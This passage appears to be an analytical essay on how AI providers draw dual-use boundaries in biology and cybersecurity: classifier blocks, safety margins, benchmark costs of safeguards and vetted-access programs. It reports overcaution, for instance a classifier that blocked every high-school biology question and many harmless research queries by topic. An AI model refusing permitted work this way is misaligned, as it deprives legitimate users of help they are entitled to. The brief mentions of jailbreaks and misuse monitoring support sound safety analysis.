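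*RA²* (2026) tests whether nearby alarming text disrupts a model's answers to harmless questions. In one prompt, a solved question about telling natural epidemics from deliberate attacks comes just before an abstract algebra question. The strictest version of the test changes only a short cue beside the harmless question and its answer. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an altered model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly beside harmless cues but only 50 beside harmful-sounding ones. Dual use can't explain this loss, because the model still has the knowledge to answer the other 20 questions and the cue stops it from using that knowledge.

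Filtering experiments give the best evidence that a model can be kept from learning one subject while still learning related ones. Rathi and Radford's models did better at biology with token filtering than with document filtering, so part of the damage from document filtering came from its imprecision. But token filtering still reduced biology performance somewhat, and these were small models tested mainly on factual knowledge. A research skill such as designing experiments may be harder to separate from its dangerous uses than facts are.

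### Where Fable draws the line

Companies that run large models have to choose a boundary before researchers settle these questions. Anthropic blocked nearly all of biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Its stated reason was that, in tests, the model could give a malicious user significant help that was not available elsewhere. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months while the company refined its classifiers.

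Anthropic had presented the model as a strong tool for drug discovery, but pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a backlash to the launch from AI researchers after it emerged that questions about biological and chemical research would go to an earlier model. In an outside test with 120 harmless academic questions, Fable 5's classifier blocked 43, including every question in high-school biology and 73% of those in virology, but none in mathematics or philosophy. The older Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The test was small and covered only one point in time, but the result is consistent with a classifier that blocks questions by topic rather than by how dangerous they are.

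Anthropic's August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, which is evidence that the dangerous details are a narrower target than the whole field. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. If it does, most of the requests the first classifier redirected could have been answered normally, even by Anthropic's cautious standard. People can now ask about symptoms and lab results with far fewer interruptions. The remaining restrictions cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the dual-use argument is most convincing.

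The next version, Fable 5.1, drew a finer line in cybersecurity. The table combines the August update with Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

| Field | Generally allowed | Sent to an Opus model |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Health questions, schoolwork, many clinical tasks | Virology, toxicology, molecular design, and other professional research and drug development |
| Cybersecurity | Finding vulnerabilities in source code | Writing exploits, penetration testing (trial attacks on a system), scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities |

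Anthropic's changes put the reply to the dual-use argument into practice by separating the search for flaws from their exploitation. Anthropic expects the changes to reduce interventions per session by about 60% for users of its coding tool. The separation isn't complete, since an attacker also has to find a flaw before exploiting it.

The classifiers still block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Anthropic explains that many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the boundary, so if the boundary lies well short of the dangerous material, these jailbreaks reach only harmless material. Anthropic says the technique that Amazon researchers found against Fable 5 was of this kind. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model that Anthropic tested could reproduce the one exploit.

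That supports the case for a margin, but it also shows a drawback. H was close to zero for those requests, because weaker models would have given the same help, yet Fable's users lost the stronger model for legitimate work. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it widened the cybersecurity margin again because the model is more capable. The safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more readily than Opus 5's.

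Limits on biology researchers have stayed tight as the models have improved. Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with more permissive safeguards, and Anthropic judged that it does not reach the next risk tier in Anthropic's policy. The company still gave it the same safeguards as Mythos 5, which restrict access to research biology. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic offers laboratories discounted plans and project credits, but biologists and chemists will be limited to Opus models for now.

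### What the blocks cost in benchmark scores

Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, so comparing their scores shows roughly how much useful ability the safeguards remove. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding by AI agents, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. The safeguards therefore remove about 8% of the score the model could otherwise reach. When the safeguards intervened on a cybersecurity task, Opus 4.8 completed it instead, so the loss would have been larger if the system had refused.

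For the next release, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research by agents. Anthropic reported a standard error of 3.5–4.5 points for its previous models on the same test, so this gap is too small to distinguish from chance. The earlier release's gap came from a different test, so comparing the two gaps doesn't show that the safeguards now reduce useful ability less.

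A general score is also a poor measure of what people lose when most of their work falls inside the blocked area. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, an early step in developing many drugs. Nearly half of the designs worked in laboratory tests, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. Molecular design is one of the subjects on which Fable redirects requests to Opus, so a drug researcher without special access can't use Fable for this work.

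How much that researcher loses also depends on Opus's safeguards. In Anthropic's later protein design test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. If the gap is similarly small on other biology tasks, sending a request to Opus protects mainly because Opus has safeguards, and less because it is a weaker model.

### Access for vetted users

Two people can send the same question about a virus, one to develop a vaccine and the other to cause an outbreak. A classifier given only the question can't distinguish between them. Programs for vetted users therefore base access on who the user is rather than on the question.

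In the earlier formula, vetting lowers p. Suppose the threshold for blocking is 1 in 1,000. If 1 in 500 virology questions from the public is dangerous, but only 1 in 50,000 from verified laboratories, the provider should block the public's questions and answer the laboratories'. The provider can do this with one model by varying the classifiers between the two groups. Unlearning changes the weights for everyone who uses the model, so it can't treat the groups differently, though removable modules like those of Roland and colleagues could.

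The terms of three programs show how companies define a trusted user:

| Program | Who can apply | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program | Security teams doing defensive work | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards |
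| OpenAI, Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services for beneficial work in the life sciences |

Approval through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program leaves all the company's other safeguards in place, so a verified biologist gets no extra help with hacking. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI says it weighs an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

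These programs help only the people they admit. When Mythos 5.1 launched, Anthropic offered it only to a set of US organizations, with plans to add others in the US and abroad. OpenAI requires a service agreement, which favors established institutions. A student or a scientist at a small foreign laboratory may have equally good reasons for wanting access but no practical way to qualify. Access for cybersecurity work seems somewhat more open. Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, describes applying to Anthropic's program after enrolling in a similar one at OpenAI.

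Providers also have to know who their users are, which is difficult at scale. The export controls on Fable 5 applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company also reports that people trying to copy its models' abilities use thousands of fake accounts. Verifying a few hundred laboratories is much easier, but someone inside an approved laboratory can still share or misuse access.

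Confirming a person's identity doesn't reveal their intent. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reported that the company had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases and objects that the company acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Checking credentials might not have settled the matter, since the people involved were scientists. Expertise can also raise H, because a trained virologist can do more with a dangerous answer than a novice.

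Monitoring after approval can catch some of what vetting misses. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to check for misuse. It is also introducing a system that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated checks there. Anthropic says the customer will do any human review by default, which protects confidential research but leaves an approved institution to investigate its own staff. Until the system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from keeping their data can use Mythos 5.2 on those terms. Anthropic then has little history to check for a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests.

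Rules that differ by group can also fail in practice. In the lapse that Constantin describes, a whole group of users, in this case contractors, remained outside a safeguard for eleven months. They were not members of an access program, but a similar lapse could occur in one.
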